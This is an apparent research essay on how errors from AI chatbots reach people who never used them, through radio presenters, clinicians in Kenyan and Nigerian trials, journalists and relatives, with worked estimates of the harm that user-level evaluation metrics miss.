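The studies disagree partly because they looked at different kinds of relationships. Most of the online cascades connected people who had weak ties, or whose only tie was that one followed the other, and it is easy to ignore a stranger's link. Nickerson studied voters who lived together. Bond and colleagues ran their experiment online, yet they found nearly all the influence between close friends, which suggests that closeness matters more than whether the message started online. A parent who asks a chatbot about a child's fever is likely to repeat the answer to the other parent, and how often people share links on Twitter is a poor guide to how often that happens.

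Averages also hide the few people who have very large audiences. Imagine that a chatbot misleads 1,000 users. 999 of them mislead an average of 0.3 other people each, about as many as in the Twitter data, for a total of about 300. The other user is a presenter with 20,000 listeners, 2% of whom, or 400 people, act on what he says. He is then responsible for more than half of the harm to non-users. A researcher who followed up 100 of the users at random would have a 90% chance of missing him, and in that case would report that hardly anything spreads.

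How far information spreads also depends on how much encouragement people need to act on it. The date of a vaccination camp can spread through single conversations, but a family may need to hear the same advice from several people before changing how it feeds a baby. Sociologists call this second kind of spread *complex contagion*. In Damon Centola's 2010 experiment with an online health community, more people signed up when their contacts were also connected to each other, so that several of them could send a reminder, than when the same number of contacts were scattered at random.

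The name of a fungicide is more like the date of the camp, because a listener can remember it, repeat it and buy the product on her next trip to town. Wrong advice to change the whole planting calendar would probably spread less, because a farmer would want to see neighbours try it first. Evaluators could therefore expect more spillover from errors in short details that people can act on quickly, such as doses, product names and dates.

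The studies also counted different things. Goel and colleagues counted people who visibly adopted or reposted an item, while the voting and village studies looked for changes in what people did or knew, even if those people never told anyone. The second approach can detect small effects spread over many people, but researchers using it are more likely to mistake some other influence for a spillover. The evidence is consistent with chains that are usually short and a first step that is sometimes very large.

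### Two influence campaigns that used ChatGPT

Almost nobody has rated how far material from chatbot users spreads. An exception is OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, which describes one covert campaign from Russia and another from Iran. Both were deliberate deceptions, unlike the presenter's mistake, but they give some idea of which channels spread material furthest.

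The Iranian campaign is the better comparison because the same operators used two channels. They invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict, and pitched the articles to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of them. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

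OpenAI rates the reach of influence campaigns on a scale from 1 to 6. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2. In a report on another campaign, OpenAI described Category 2 as activity on several platforms with little sign that real people picked up or widely shared the content.

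OpenAI rated the Russian campaign a 5, the highest rating it has given to any campaign it has disrupted. Its operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet covered one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who support Bandera from entering the country.

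This long chain, from a fake email to a school, two newspapers and a politician on another continent, is weak evidence about AI. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material. They also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warned against accepting their claims about their impact.

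The ratings don't count people who were misled either. NPR reports that OpenAI considered the Russian campaign the widest-reaching because a political figure had responded publicly. One politician's reaction can raise the rating even if few other people heard the story, and most of an outlet's 2 million followers may have skipped the Iranian articles. Some of those articles appeared in places with little editorial control. The American site Daily Kos told NPR that one of the invented journalists had posted in its community section, where anyone can sign up to publish and staff don't review posts before they appear.

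Even so, the difference between the articles and the comments fits the Twitter research. Bot Mutiny reports the same pattern across the 30 campaigns OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years. Campaigns that placed material in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. An existing audience seems to have mattered more than the number of messages, although OpenAI can only count the campaigns it catches.

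### From a chatbot user to someone who never used one

None of this research tracks a belief from a chatbot user to another person, and no published experiment seems to do so. The persuasion and picture-guessing studies followed only their own participants.

In the closest attempt, *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) put a chatbot into small online groups. They recruited 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. In sessions of 10 to 28 people, participants rated how strongly they believed a statement about immigration, inflation, fuel or overpopulation, and explained why. They then read other responses and could change their rating. The control group read responses from three other participants. Everyone else read responses from two other participants and one from a chatbot that adapted its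 argument to the reader's preferred news sources and style of reasoning.

The researchers told the chatbot whether each statement was true, so it always argued for the right answer. On a five-point scale, people who saw its response moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, compared with 0.10 in the control group. Participants then chose three others to follow in the next round. About 70% of those who could follow the chatbot did so at least once. They also chose human participants with more accurate answers than the control group did, even after the researchers excluded the most accurate account each person followed.

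This is evidence that a chatbot can change whom people listen to as well as what they believe. Proma and colleagues warn that a similar bot built to mislead could spread misinformation in the same way. Their experiment did not test that, and false answers might be less convincing to people who can compare them with what others say.

The chatbot condition also had no non-users, because every participant had a personal bot. The researchers therefore cannot tell how much anyone would have changed after reading only responses from people who had seen a bot's argument. In each round, participants also read responses that their peers had written before seeing the bot's argument about the statement under discussion. The experiment could have tested transmission if only half of each group had seen the bot and the other half had read what those people wrote afterwards.

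## Do intermediaries correct a model's errors or pass them on?

How much of a chatbot's error reaches non-users depends on how often intermediaries catch the model's mistakes and how often they add their own.

Medicine offers the most direct evidence, because clinicians use the model, patients do not, and researchers can check on the patients.

### A trial with clinical officers in Nairobi

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) tested a tool called AI Consult in 2025 at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinics belong to Penda Health, a private network, and most consultations there are with clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to have the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients.

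AI Consult runs OpenAI's GPT-4o inside the patient record. As the officer enters symptoms, a diagnosis and prescriptions, the model automatically checks them and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it finds a problem. The officer then decides whether to change anything. Patients did not know whether their officer had the tool.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Family physicians who did not know which group a patient was in then decided which events counted as treatment failure.

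The officers' paperwork improved with AI: in a review of 2,000 consultations, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The researchers also found no difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may have been in their notes rather than the care they gave.

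Patients may have saved a little money. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with AI, and the model cost 4 cents per patient to run.

### Why the adjusted result points the other way

The raw figures show slightly more failures with AI, an odds ratio of about 1.08. But Agweyu and colleagues report an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, which would mean fewer failures. Their statistical model allows the underlying failure rate to differ by clinic and by officer, so it relies largely on comparisons between officers at the same clinic.

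This matters because the share of patients seen by officers with AI differed between clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 of the patients in the analysis and officers without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where officers with AI saw most of the patients, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is.

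An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 2 of 200 (1%) | 10 of 800 (1.25%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) |

Officers with AI did better at each clinic (odds ratios of 0.74 and 0.80) but worse overall, because they saw most of the sicker patients.

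Neither figure from the real trial establishes an effect. The raw difference is eight patients, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in failures to a slight increase. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

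The researchers had planned the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, and the result makes a benefit that large unlikely. It provides much less evidence about rare, serious harm. Seventeen patients without AI and 14 with it died or went to hospital, and the researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events could take more than 100,000 patients.

### How officers responded to the alerts

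The physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, which mark critical problems. They judged 92% to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians judged the officer's response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

Officers clearly did not simply follow the model's alerts. But when nine in ten alerts are sound, an officer who ignores many of them is likely to discard far more valid corrections than errors. The same scepticism that protects non-users from a bad model deprives them of some of the benefit of a good one. This scepticism may be one reason the tool made so little difference to patients.

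### An earlier study at the same clinics

A few months earlier, the tool had seemed to help much more. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics, where about half the clinicians had AI Consult. Independent physicians read the notes from 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. All the clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said it improved their care. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

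When the clinics telephoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered the call. The two studies therefore agree more than their headline results suggest, because both found better notes and neither found a clear change in patients.

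Physicians who read notes can judge only what the clinician wrote down. By the end of the earlier study, a typical note was about 600 characters with AI and 490 without, and a reviewer may mistake a fuller note for better care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately more often than chance on whether it contained an error. The improvement was larger when AI models graded the notes. GPT-4.1's ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors, compared with 13% fewer in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because another AI model had already checked the same notes and prompted clinicians to fix them.

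Asking patients whether they are satisfied can also mislead. Patients who received medicines that the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Some probably wanted medicine and were pleased to get it.

The clinicians' response to the tool depended heavily on how the clinics managed them. At first, 35 to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who could not. A developer who tests only the model cannot predict such a change, because the same output had different effects before and after the coaching.

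Clinicians with AI also learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out. The share of their visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%. The later trial began four days after the earlier study ended. If some officers in its control group had already used AI Consult for weeks, they may have kept some of what they had learned, which would make the tool look less useful than it was.

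### Health workers in Kano

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to judge the care of patients they had examined themselves. The study took place at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 660 patients and 21 community health workers. These workers have a three-year diploma and are often the main source of care in areas with few doctors. Each visit had four steps:

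1. A health worker questioned and examined the patient and wrote a care plan.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it.
3. A physician examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
4. The physician later graded the worker's original and revised plans, labelled A and B in random order.

The health workers in this study ordered no tests, gave no treatment and told patients nothing about their diagnosis, so the researchers could watch them accept bad advice from the model without any patient being harmed. As a result, the study has no patient outcomes, only physicians' estimates of the harm each plan would have done. The workers may also have been less careful because they knew that a physician would treat the patient.

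After seeing the model's advice, the clinicians changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. They said the model helped them give better care in 95% of visits. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, though 56% of them said in a final survey that it sometimes made errors. Clinicians had to write an explanation to report an error during a visit, which may have discouraged reporting.

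The physicians saw little or no improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans and in about one percentage point fewer of the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%. The number of tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. There was weak evidence that the model prevented a few of the most harmful plans.

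The model's effect on laboratory testing was also mixed. It led workers to drop many unnecessary malaria tests but to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infections. Only one test of each added type came back positive.

Academic physicians who had never met the patients compared the plans for 59 of them on paper and found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans. The physicians who had examined those patients found a difference of under 4 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, while the physicians on site may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep up the treatment.

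In both countries, users were pleased and their notes looked better to at least some reviewers, but any benefit to patients was small or uncertain. A user-level metric based on satisfaction or written work would have shown success in both.

### Which advice the health workers followed

Abaluck and colleagues also examined whether workers could tell good advice from bad. The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear. Workers followed about a third of the suggestions. The table shows how often they followed each kind, calculated from the study's averages.

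| Suggested change | Followed if it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed if it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| All suggestions | 37% | 34% |

Overall, workers were barely better than chance at picking the helpful suggestions. They did better with prescriptions and advice to patients, perhaps because they knew more about these. With tests, they could hardly tell helpful suggestions from unhelpful ones, and more than half of the model's suggestions about tests were unhelpful.

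These results need caution because another AI model classified the suggestions and determined which ones the workers had followed, and because the study used the physician's plan as the standard, though physicians also make mistakes. But the workers had been told in training to treat the model's feedback as potentially flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with. The warnings to check answers that many chatbots display are unlikely to achieve more with people who have less training.

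An intermediary can also turn good advice into an error. In one case, the model's advice to a worker was to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment. The worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria drugs. The patient happened to have malaria, so the treatment would have been correct.

### Radio presenters and relatives

Presenters and relatives are probably worse at catching errors than these clinicians. A health worker has a diploma and can examine the patient, and in both countries the workers wrote down their own findings or plan before they saw the model's comments. The presenter in Malawi had only a caller's description. He asked the chatbot because he had no answer of his own, so he had nothing to compare its reply with. He also kept no record of the advice that anyone could review later.

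A relative has some advantages over a presenter. A mother who asks a model about her son's fever can look at him, notice that a symptom doesn't fit, and ask again the next morning if he is worse. Her mistakes will also reach fewer people. But children usually recover from a fever whatever their parents do, so she could easily credit bad advice with the recovery.

Whether people find out that an answer was wrong seems to matter a lot. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five of their answers with an AI adviser. The researchers had told the adviser which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

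When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants did not notice which model was reliable. The model that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right did no better, at 38%.

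A presenter gets very little of this feedback. He never sees the callers' fields, and a farmer who loses her crop may blame the weather or the seed. A clinician who treats someone wrongly will sometimes see the patient again, though many patients go elsewhere.

Feedback can also make people trust a good model too much. In the first experiment, participants who had seen the adviser get four answers right then discussed a question on which they felt unsure. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, 96% accepted it, though only 24 people were in this position. This situation is closer to ordinary chatbot use than one in which the model is always wrong. A presenter whose chatbot has been right about maize all season has little reason to check its next answer, even if that answer is wrong.

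As in Google DeepMind's manipulation study, the researchers had told the model to persuade people, in this case even with false information. Participants in the first two experiments were psychology students with nothing at stake, so a presenter who cares about his reputation might check more than they did. But the students had read that the adviser might be wrong, which should have made them more cautious.

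### Errors that journalists published

AI errors regularly get past journalists, whose job includes checking facts. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is the trade publication Press Gazette's running list of such mistakes, at outlets ranging from the Mississippi Free Press to the New York Times. The Washington Sun also removed or corrected articles that had used AI improperly, and replaced at least one with an editor's note, according to Editor and Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI*.

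Some journalists have quoted experts who do not exist. Waugh (2026) exposed one in September in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*. In July, Waugh (2026) reported on three other widely published experts who appeared to be invented, in *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content*. Unlike the presenter's mistake, passing off an invented expert as real is deception, but it tests the same safeguard. It is also much easier to check whether a therapist exists than to diagnose a problem with someone's maize.

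These cases show that editorial checks can fail, but not how often. Nobody publishes a list of the AI errors that editors caught, and published errors that readers never noticed go unrecorded too. Editors could estimate how often checks fail by inserting known mistakes into AI-assisted drafts and counting how many their staff miss before publication.

Errors on the radio are harder to correct than errors in an online article, because a listener who misses next week's programme will not hear the correction.

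### What the intermediary would have said without the model

A wrong answer that reaches a non-user may not be harm the model caused. Without a chatbot, the presenter might have guessed that the streaks were leaf spot, or found the same mistake on a website. The model's effect is the difference between what listeners heard and what they would have heard without it.

The Nigerian study measures this unusually well because each health worker wrote a plan for the same patient before and after seeing the model's advice. Almost two thirds of the original plans contained errors, so most of the errors in the revised plans can't be attributed to the model. The comparison could still miss slower changes, because workers who rely on a model for years may write worse initial plans, or better ones if they learn from it, as the clinicians in Nairobi seemed to.

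For journalists and presenters, the usual alternative to a chatbot is a search engine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares the two on 15 false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote two questions about each story. One was neutral and the other assumed the story was true. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines in July 2026.

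The chatbots corrected the false story about three quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots failed to challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while search engines offered only false information in 18 of 120 searches (15%). The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the ordinary links, though Google's summaries did much better than Bing's.

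The comparison favored search engines, because NPR counted a search as a success if even one relevant link on the first page did not repeat the falsehood. A hurried journalist might click on a link that did. The sample was also small, at 15 stories, and Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use.

Presenters can also make a partly correct answer wrong by reading out only part of it. When NPR asked Meta AI about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Meta AI added that it could not find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. A presenter who read out only the beginning would have broadcast the false story without that warning.

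NPR tested chatbots only in English, and they may do less well on the questions that African presenters ask. In a separate audit, NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin, though it designed some of its prompts to elicit false claims. Abu-Fadel also cites research in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had covered, but only 76% of those that none had covered. Few fact-checkers write about maize diseases in Chichewa. A search engine would also find little on the subject in that language, so the chatbot could still be the better source.

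Often the alternative is that the presenter says nothing. With a backlog of callers like Farm Radio International's, a chatbot would often supply an answer where there would have been none. Suppose, in another invented example, that a presenter gets 100 questions in a season:

| | Without a chatbot | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered on air | 40 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 30 | 85 |
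| Wrong answers | 10 | 15 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 25% | 15% |

The chatbot makes his answers more reliable, and listeners hear 55 more correct ones. They also hear five more wrong ones, because he now answers questions he used to leave unanswered. The harm from wrong answers therefore increases, but an evaluator who compared only error rates would conclude that it had fallen. Whether listeners are better off overall depends on how much a correct answer helps them and how much a wrong one harms them.

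Likewise, the chatbot made no difference to the woman who bought the fungicide if the presenter would have guessed leaf spot anyway, but it cost her the school fees if he would otherwise have told his listeners that he didn't know.

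## How large a share of the harm user-level metrics miss

Suppose a chatbot convinces 2,000 of its users of the same false claim, and each person who believes it convinces 0.3 other people on average. The 2,000 users convince 600 people, who convince 180 more, who convince 54, and so on, until about 2,860 people believe it. A survey of users would find 2,000 of them and miss the other 860, or 30% of the total.

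The missed share equals the pass-on number, *R*, which is 0.3 here. If the chatbot misleads *D* users and *R* is below 1, then:

total = D + DR + DR² + DR³ + … = D / (1 − R)

missed share = 1 − D / total = R

User-level metrics therefore miss most of the harm only if *R* is above one half. If *R* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the claim spreads until it has reached everyone who would believe it. The online cascades averaged between 1.1 and 1.4 people, which implies an *R* of about 0.09 to 0.29. If chatbot errors spread the same way, user-level metrics would miss about 9% to 29% of the harm.

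The formula assumes that the claim harms every believer equally, that nobody hears it from two people, and that *R* is the same at every step. The last assumption often fails. In Nickerson's voting experiments, about 60% of the effect passed to a housemate. If the housemates influenced nobody else, the missed share would be 0.6 / 1.6, or 38%. If the user is a radio presenter, the first step reaches far more people than any later one.

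### Adding radio presenters

In this invented example, 10,000 people use a chatbot and 2,000 of them come to believe a false claim. Ten of the users are radio presenters with 50,000 listeners each. Each presenter has a 10% chance of airing the claim, and 2% of listeners who hear it believe it. On average, one presenter airs it and convinces 1,000 listeners. Everyone who believes the claim then passes it on as before, with an *R* of 0.3.

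If *B* is the number of people convinced by a broadcast, the formulas become:

total = (D + B) / (1 − R) = 3,000 / 0.7 ≈ 4,290

missed share = (B + RD) / (D + B) = 1,600 / 3,000 ≈ 53%

| Chance that each presenter airs the claim | People convinced by a broadcast | Everyone who believes the claim | Missed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the same as having no presenters) | 0 | 2,860 | 30% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 4,290 | 53% |
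| 30% | 3,000 | 7,140 | 72% |

One user in a thousand is enough to raise the missed share from under a third to over half. With these numbers, the missed share passes 50% once broadcasts convince more than 800 people. That happens if each presenter has more than an 8% chance of airing the claim. This chance depends on how well presenters filter errors, which nobody has measured.

In the last row, presenters air the claim more often than ordinary users believe it (30% versus 20%). That could happen if presenters read answers aloud without deciding whether they believe them.

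These are averages over many false claims, and individual claims would vary widely. If each of the ten presenters has a 10% chance of airing a claim, there is a 35% chance that none of them does, and the missed share is then 30%. There is a 26% chance that two or more air it, and the missed share is then at least 65%. An evaluator who followed one false claim and found that it never aired would therefore learn little about the next one.

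### Why a random sample misses the presenters

A researcher who picks 500 of these users at random has a 61% chance of getting no presenters (0.999 to the power of 500). A sample of about 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Even then, most presenters never aired the claim. If only one of the 10,000 users did, a sample of 500 has a 5% chance of including that user. In the other 95% of samples, the researcher would estimate the missed share at about 30%. A sample that included the presenter would show about 100 misled users and 1,000 convinced listeners, raising the estimate to 94%. No sample of 500 would give an estimate close to the true 53%.

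Researchers could fix this by seeking out presenters deliberately. They could get a list of stations from the broadcasting regulator, interview all ten presenters and 490 other users, and then weight each group by its real size, so that each ordinary user counts as about 20 people and each presenter counts as one. The same approach would work for clinicians and farm advisers, because lists of them exist. There is no list of people who ask chatbots questions for their relatives, so a general survey would have to ask users whom their last question was for.

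In a country with thousands of presenters, the researcher could interview only some of them. If 10 of the 100 interviewed had aired the claim, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 5% to 17%. The missed share could then be from about 45% to 63%, even if the researcher knew every other number exactly.

Evaluators could also weight each user's errors by the number of people that user is likely to convince. This is better than weighting by audience size, which would give the ten presenters 98% of the score because they have 500,000 listeners between them. Each presenter is likely to convince 50,000 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 100, people. An ordinary user in the example has a one in five chance of believing the claim, so a presenter would still count for as much as 500 ordinary users. This would justify testing a chatbot more heavily on the subjects and languages in which presenters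 use it.

### What developers' usage studies show

To find intermediaries in their logs, chatbot companies could classify conversations by who the answer is for. Scripts, sermons and advice about patients would be obvious categories. The companies' published studies include some related tasks, but none of their categories identifies who will receive the answer.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) describes how people used personal ChatGPT accounts between July 2024 and September 2026. According to the guide OpenAI published with the first version of the data, language models classify 100,000 messages a month by topic. They also sort American messages into 332 work activities, such as gathering information for news stories, developing news or entertainment content, and developing treatment plans for patients.

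These labels describe the task, and people with very different audiences can have the same task. OpenAI's instructions to the classifier list a request to summarise the Book of Matthew as an example of generating an argument or summary. A pastor preparing a sermon would get the same label as a student writing an essay. The instructions also list "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a message that is probably not for work. The Cameroonian presenter's question to a chatbot about a caller's health problem could easily get that label too.

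In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations with its Claude models by more than 30 types of output. Of the conversations that produced blog posts or articles, 81% were for work. Only 13% of creative writing was for work, but most of that was short video scripts, screenplays and speeches, which people usually write for an audience. Anthropic cautions that the type of output does not show its purpose. A presenter's question about maize would probably count as an explanation or as guidance. Together, these two types make up 28% of conversations, and more than 80% of guidance was for personal use.

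A longer list of tasks would help somewhat. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) matched more than four million Claude conversations to a US government list of work tasks, which has about 20,000 entries according to Anthropic. But people often use chatbots for work outside their own occupation. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) found that 43.5% of ChatGPT messages about occupation-specific tasks were about a task associated with an occupation other than the user's. A question about drug doses is therefore weak evidence that the person asking is a clinician.

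Looking at all of a user's conversations together should work better. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) used a model to summarise each user's conversations before labelling them one by one. Someone who asks about maize on Monday, a sick goat on Tuesday and a running order for a programme on Wednesday is probably a presenter, although no single question would show that.

Even a good classifier would be wrong about most of the people it flagged, because presenters are so rare. Suppose it recognises 90% of presenters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it would flag nine presenters and about 100 other people, so only 8% of those flagged would be presenters. The classifier would be too inaccurate for counting presenters, but they would be about 80 times as common among flagged users as in a random sample. A company could therefore use it to decide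 whom to survey.

Anthropic has already linked the survey answers of about 9,700 users to a sample of each person's sessions, to study how people's use of Claude related to their expectations about work. The same method would be useful here if the survey also included a question about who else saw or heard an answer. But the survey left out anyone with fewer than five sessions between mid-May and early June, so it would have excluded a presenter who consulted Claude once a week.

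The published figures suggest that use by intermediaries is growing. OpenAI (2026) lists content creation and health-related documentation among the fastest-growing workplace tasks in the first quarter of the year.

### Privacy limits and missing data

Companies protect users' privacy by hiding small groups, which include intermediaries. OpenAI merges rare work activities into an "Other" category, adds random noise to its figures and rounds shares to the nearest 0.1%. An activity that made up fewer than one in 2,000 messages would appear as zero, even if each of those messages reached thousands of people.

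Anthropic's system for studying conversations, Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), has a similar limit. It groups similar conversations and summarises each group, so that staff do not have to read the conversations themselves. It discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. It also treats as private anything that could identify a 15-person business, and a rural radio station may be smaller than that. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, even when the consequences are serious.

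Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so cost isn't the obstacle. Anthropic removes some of these privacy protections when it looks for abuse, and staff with special permission can then trace results to individual accounts. A company could therefore study intermediaries in more detail than it publishes, but it would be profiling clergy, journalists and clinicians who had broken no rules.

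Removing names does not fully solve this problem. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tests whether a language model can predict people's demographics from their ChatGPT conversations, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from summaries like Clio's. A model that can infer from a man's questions that he is a pastor might also infer that he is ill.

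Consumer data leave out some of the most important intermediaries. In the best-studied case of a model influencing people's care through a professional, Penda Health's clinical officers used GPT-4o inside their patient records, so their consultations would not appear in OpenAI's figures for personal ChatGPT accounts. The results in *Clio* also exclude business customers, so they would miss a similar case.

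Researchers can avoid depending on companies by asking users to donate their chat histories. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A program on each participant's device removed names and contact details before the upload. When the researchers let software group the conversations without fixed categories, they found uses that are hidden under OpenAI's topics, such as religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan.

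They also read 400 conversations in full. In one, a Brazilian user pasted a verse of scripture, asked for an explanation, and then described a religious role they were preparing for. This person may repeat the answer to a congregation, but a label such as "seeking information" would not show that.

The participants came from a website for paid online tasks, so they are unlikely to include many established presenters or clergy. Even if one in 1,000 people recruited this way were a presenter, there would be a 29% chance that a sample of 1,252 included none. Researchers could instead recruit presenters directly and compare their donated chats with recordings of their programmes, to measure how often a wrong answer gets on air and what the presenter changes before broadcasting it. However, the presenters' consent would not cover their callers, and in a small village a description of someone's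 illness can identify them even without a name.

Logs and recordings don't show whether listeners believed what they heard, so only a study of listeners could establish how many did. In the example, the missed share would fall from 53% to 45% if 1.1% of listeners believed the claim instead of 2%.

### Unequal harm, overlapping audiences and corrections

A false belief can harm some people more than others, but the calculations so far count everyone who holds one equally. The presenter's mistake about maize harmed his listener far more than it harmed him, while bad dieting advice may harm mainly the user.

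The table shows how the missed share in the example changes if the average non-user suffers a quarter as much harm as the average misled user, the same amount, or four times as much.

| Chance that each presenter airs the claim | A quarter as much | The same | Four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 30% | 63% |
| 10% | 22% | 53% | 82% |
| 30% | 39% | 72% | 91% |

The share of harm that user-level metrics miss depends as much on how severely non-users are harmed as on how many presenters air the claim. The metrics miss most of the harm if non-users suffer four times as much as users, even when no presenter airs the claim, but they capture most of it if non-users suffer a quarter as much, even when three presenters in ten air it.

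Evaluators could adapt existing scoring methods to estimate severity. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates how likely an answer is to harm a particular user and how severe the harm would be, each on a seven-point scale. The answer would score low on likelihood for a presenter who grows no maize, but evaluators could score it again for a typical listener with a field of maize and little money.

Overlapping audiences usually reduce the missed share. If 200 of the 1,000 listeners already believed the claim because the chatbot had told them, the broadcast would convince only 800 new people, and the missed share would fall to 50%.

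The example also assumes that the ten presenters have separate audiences, which is unrealistic at a large scale. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's more than a billion users were a presenter with 50,000 listeners, their audiences would total over 50 billion people, more than six times the world's population. Presenters must therefore be rarer than in the example, or have smaller or heavily overlapping audiences.

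Suppose the 10,000 users live in a district of 100,000 adults, and each presenter reaches a random half of them. If three presenters air the claim, their audiences add up to 150,000, but only 87,500 different people hear it. If hearing it again makes no difference, 1,750 people believe it rather than 3,000, and the missed share is 63% instead of 72%. But repetition could make the claim more convincing, which would make the reduction smaller.

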